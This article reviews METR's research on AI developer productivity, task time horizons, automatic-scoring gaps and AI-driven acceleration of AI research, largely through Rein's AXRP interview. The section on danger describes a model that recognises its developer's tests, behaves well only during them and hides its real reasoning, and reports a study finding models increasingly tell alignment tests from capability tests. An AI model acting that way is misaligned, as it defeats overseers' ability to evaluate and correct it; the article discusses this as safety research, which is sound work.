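Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspected that the developers were slow because they were still learning to use them. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours did seem to work faster with AI. But after the paper came out, a second developer admitted misreporting their experience, which was over 100 hours. Including that person's tasks cut the estimated speed-up for developers with more than 50 hours from about 25% to about zero. Two people are too few to rule out a benefit from much longer practice.

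Ruby, one of the participants, suggested another possible explanation in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. While a prompt was running, Ruby would open social media and stay there long after it had finished, though much less during the trial than in ordinary work. Developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when they could use AI. They spent only about 4% of their time waiting for the model, so faster models alone would not have removed the slowdown.

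On the jobs with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by the length of the video and 24% by the times developers reported themselves, so errors in self-reporting are unlikely to explain it. There is also no good evidence that developers used AI to do more than the job required. With AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the job, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and those who said their jobs had grown were slowed down less than the others.

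The small number of developers is a more serious weakness. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, reproduces the 19% exactly, but with a stricter method for small samples, its interval runs from a 0.2% saving to a 42% slowdown and so just includes no effect. That weakens the claim that AI slowed these developers down, but their belief that AI had saved them a fifth of their time is still far outside both intervals.

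Becker and colleagues limited the result to experienced developers working on large projects they knew well with the tools of early 2025. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task a developer knew best, and several participants found AI useful for unfamiliar ones. Many readers had recently taken METR's time-horizon paper to be about all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a program can score. METR (2025) wrote that this misreading led it to put details such as the developers' experience and the size of their projects on the trial's main graph.

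### The 2026 follow-up

After the trial, one participant told METR that they would be unlikely to join another because they didn't want to give up AI on half their work. This reluctance became the main problem with the next experiment. Starting in August 2025, METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. It again decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

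METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers (interval: 38% saving to 9% slowdown) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% saving to 9% slowdown). Both intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's analysis of the same data (TFD, 2026), estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

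METR considered its figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Each such job would have counted as a 90% time saving, but none were included when jobs were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The lower pay probably made people pickier too. One developer finished none of the jobs that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any single job had taken.

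METR concluded from interviews that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it called the experiment "only very weak evidence" of how much. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, and trials that give everyone the same tasks. Another option is to have each developer use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would probably deter even more of those who rely on AI from taking part.

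METR has also gone back to asking people how much AI helps them, even though developers' estimates in the first trial were wrong. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff estimated a smaller change in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been.

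## What does Rein think the measurements show?

Daniel Filan interviewed Rein for AXRP in late September 2025 and published the conversation in January 2026. It is Rein's fullest public account of what people can learn from time horizons. Rein thought the growth in task length had been surprisingly steady, but was unsure how to judge danger from a time horizon. Readers can check some of Rein's expectations against METR's later results.

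### Why length rather than expertise

Researchers usually show that one model is smarter than another by testing both on problems that fewer and fewer people can solve. According to The Transcript Desk, Rein described GPQA as part of that tradition in the Scarfe interview. By 2025 models could answer most of its questions and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they still often failed at tasks slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein told Filan that "they're geniuses in some sense, but they're kind of idiots still", and he wanted a measure that would show these weaknesses.

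Filan worried that timing only people who can do a task hides how hard it is. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out and measure something closer to agency, or roughly the number of actions a task requires. Knowledge that takes people years to acquire can be easy for a machine to acquire. In the 1940s, anyone who judged the difficulty of multiplying ten-digit numbers by what people were paid to do it would have expected machines to struggle with it for a long time. For the same reason, Rein doubted that a task's market price would predict AI success better than its length.

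Counting the actions directly might be even better, but Rein had found it hard to define an action and had grown pessimistic about the idea. Length is an imperfect substitute. For example, one of METR's long tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. Rein says this task depends more on expertise than on taking many steps.

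Researchers can also isolate a single skill, for instance by counting how many times a model can repeat a basic operation before it makes a mistake. Rein thought such tests could help set bounds on what models can do, but was "pretty pessimistic" about understanding models that way. Neural networks are inconsistent, and one that fails a simple test may still do impressive work. Rein therefore leaned towards averaging over realistic tasks that matter for decisions such as whether to release a model. However, a failure on a realistic task seldom shows which skill the model lacked.

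### Why a steady trend surprised Rein

Rein had doubted that plotting AI progress against time would show anything regular, because progress seemed to depend on arbitrary decisions by individual companies, or on which of them Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, happened to favour. When the trend turned out to be steady, Rein became much more interested in economics, and now thinks of the trend as closer to an economic model than a benchmark result, because it reflects firms competing to train better models with limited money and chips. Their combined progress can be smooth even if each individual decision looks arbitrary.

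The trend may not continue. If growing budgets drive it, it will slow down once the economy can't pay for ever larger data centres. New training methods could change it too. Rein said METR would love to make good forecasts but found it very hard, and that even METR's staff disagreed about how capable current models were.

Filan asked whether horizons were growing only because people were spending more to run each model. A model that could do a month's work would be of little use if it cost more than a month's wages. Rein said METR's agents had a budget of about eight million tokens (fragments of words) per task, which on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert. Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually.

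### The danger, and the 40-hour rule of thumb

AI progress depends on labour, computing power and data. Rein said METR was most worried that AI systems would supply most of the labour and so speed up their own development. A single organisation could then gain a great deal of power very quickly. Its safety checks might also stop working. A model that understood exactly how its developer tested it could behave well only during tests, or write harmless-looking reasoning while hiding its real reasoning. A company racing to make progress might not notice in time.

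This would require, among other things, that models can tell tests of alignment from tests of capability. According to METR's summary of November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to do this, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. That doesn't show that the models behave differently as a result.

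Rein was unsure whether a runaway acceleration was possible. Adding many more AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips to run their experiments, and a shortage of data could also hold them back.

When asked how long a horizon would have to be before this became a serious concern, Rein suggested one working week, or 40 hours, as a rough heuristic. At that point, it would be at least plausible to hand weeks of work to AI systems. GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was about 2.25 hours, a little over four doublings short of 40 hours. The horizon would reach 40 hours around the end of 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in early 2028 if it doubled every seven.

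Rein would have been more confident in this threshold before METR's developer trial, in which AI slowed programmers down even though they believed it had sped them up. Even a model with a long time horizon might add little if people can't specify the work clearly enough, or if automatic scoring has exaggerated what the model can do.

A newer pilot gives some evidence that better models speed up research work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, a problem that had spoiled METR's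 earlier follow-up. But the pilot compared two models rather than AI with no AI, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure.

### Are software tasks too narrow?

METR's tasks are mostly about software, where AI companies have put much of their effort, so the results may overstate what models can do elsewhere. Rein called this a legitimate concern. But if the companies' training methods are general, extending them to other work may mostly take commercial effort.

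Kwa led a follow-up on other fields, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which relied on rougher estimates of how long tasks take people. As Rein summarised it, question-answering benchmarks gave similar doubling times and even fairly similar horizons, while self-driving improved more slowly. On tasks that involve clicking around ordinary computer programs, horizons doubled at a similar rate but were only a couple of minutes long, which Rein found confusing. In the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

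In a sharper version of the objection, Filan said that if AI needs five skills to improve itself, having four is very different from having all five. Rein hoped that performance on a diverse enough set of tasks would predict performance on skills the tasks didn't test. METR had not checked this, which would require a separate set of tasks that differed systematically from the rest. Rein's reply here is his weakest, because success on many well-defined programming tasks may not be good evidence that a model can choose a good research question.

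METR has since added tasks of that kind, which appear in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are improving at work that calls for judgement but remain weaker at it than at coding.

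### Does automatic scoring flatter the models?

In the weeks before the AXRP interview, Rein had been checking dozens of attempts at SWE-bench by hand. This benchmark uses real problems from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. Rein wanted to know whether the tests rejected good solutions that differed from the original human one, and whether solutions that passed broke other code.

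METR's March 2026 study of maintainers' decisions addressed both questions. The Decoder names its researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, so it was not Rein's project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as if deciding whether to merge them into the project. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

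The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On that scale, maintainers' approval was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Some of the AI solutions that passed the tests but not the review had poor style, while some broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the problem. The tests rarely rejected good solutions, doing so on only one of 27 problems checked.

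The models had a single attempt, while human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting or feedback could fix many of the faults.

This matters less for the trend than for any single horizon. Suppose automatic scoring makes every model's horizon look four times too long. With a four-month doubling time, models would reach a given true horizon eight months later than the graph shows, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the gap were growing. Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a growing gap.

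### Messy tasks and constant failure rates

Agents also do worse on messier tasks, even when those tasks take people no longer. Rein agreed that messiness matters but said that people disagree about what counts as messy. One of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, since each comes with instructions and a scoring program. In real work, working out what to do is often a large part of the problem. Rein guessed that METR would keep using time horizons but adjust them for factors such as messiness.

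Toby Ord has proposed a simpler explanation for why models fail at long tasks. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for every minute of work the task would take a person. With a 50% horizon of *h* and a task length of *t*, that gives

P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The made-up model with a one-hour horizon then has a 2^(−4), or about 6%, chance of success on a four-hour task, compared with 23% under the logistic curve. On a 15-minute task its chance is 84%, compared with 77%, so the two formulas differ most on long tasks.

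Rein said the logistic curve fitted METR's data better, but he wasn't sure how much that should count against a simpler model. The logistic curve has an extra adjustable number, and METR's data combine many kinds of task that may have different failure rates.

Tasks of similar length almost certainly differ in their failure rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all of six runs on only 1.6% of them. A mixture of failure rates also produces a flatter curve than Ord's formula, because as tasks get longer, most of the remaining successes come from tasks with low failure rates. Ord could therefore be right about individual tasks even though the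 logistic curve describes the whole set better.

### Four hours, eight hours, sixteen hours

Rein's best guess, held with low confidence, was that horizons had been doubling every four months since 2024, faster than the seven-month average since 2019. But Rein called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to 10 or 15 data points. Rein told AXRP that if the faster trend held, horizons would reach four hours by the end of 2025, eight by spring 2026 and 16 by autumn.

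The table starts from GPT-5's 2.25 hours in August 2025 and compares both trends with METR's later estimates.

| Date | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.9 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 4.1 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| August 2026 | 18 hours | 7.4 hours | None published by early October |

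The first two estimates exceed Rein's figures, but they are less precise than they look. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which is wide enough to fit either trend. METR also added tasks to its set in January 2026, so part of the rise since GPT-5 may come from that change.

Rein's third figure was at the limit of what METR could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had noted in January that even the enlarged set contained relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do, so small changes in the results can change the estimate a lot. The November update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The four-month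 trend has therefore held up better than the seven-month one, though METR's original tasks could not confirm the 16-hour figure.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Rein described horizons as an indirect way to find out how close AI is to accelerating its own development. In November 2026 METR published a more direct attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which lists the organisation rather than individual researchers as its author. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

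METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate drew partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index's growth rate had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The increase was 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

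Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Like time horizons, the estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks.

METR's assessment does bear on Rein's question about bottlenecks. Tom Davidson, whose economic modelling Rein had recommended to Filan, argued that a doubling driven by extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop any large speed-up. He added that the shortage could still limit progress later (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, compared it with Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the earlier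 rate, plausibly because of AI. She concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

A twofold speed-up is well short of the runaway process Rein described, in which each improvement speeds up the next. But it suggests that AI can contribute a great deal to AI research before anyone can reliably measure a 40-hour horizon.

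### How long will capability tests be useful?

Rein's first doubt about the future of this work was that tasks that take people weeks or months are expensive to create and to time. By June 2026 METR was already short of hard tasks. It ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and METR (2026) reported that it could not use them to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in a more open-ended task. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

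Near the end of the interview, Rein doubted that further capability tests, even with better tasks, would add much to an estimate of risk once AI systems could do AI research very effectively. Rein asked whether the risk would then be "maximum" and answered "Probably not", because developers would still monitor their systems and use other methods to control them. The danger from a very capable model would depend on how well those measures worked. METR had begun to develop ways to measure how easily people can monitor a model, which Rein found exciting but had not yet worked on.
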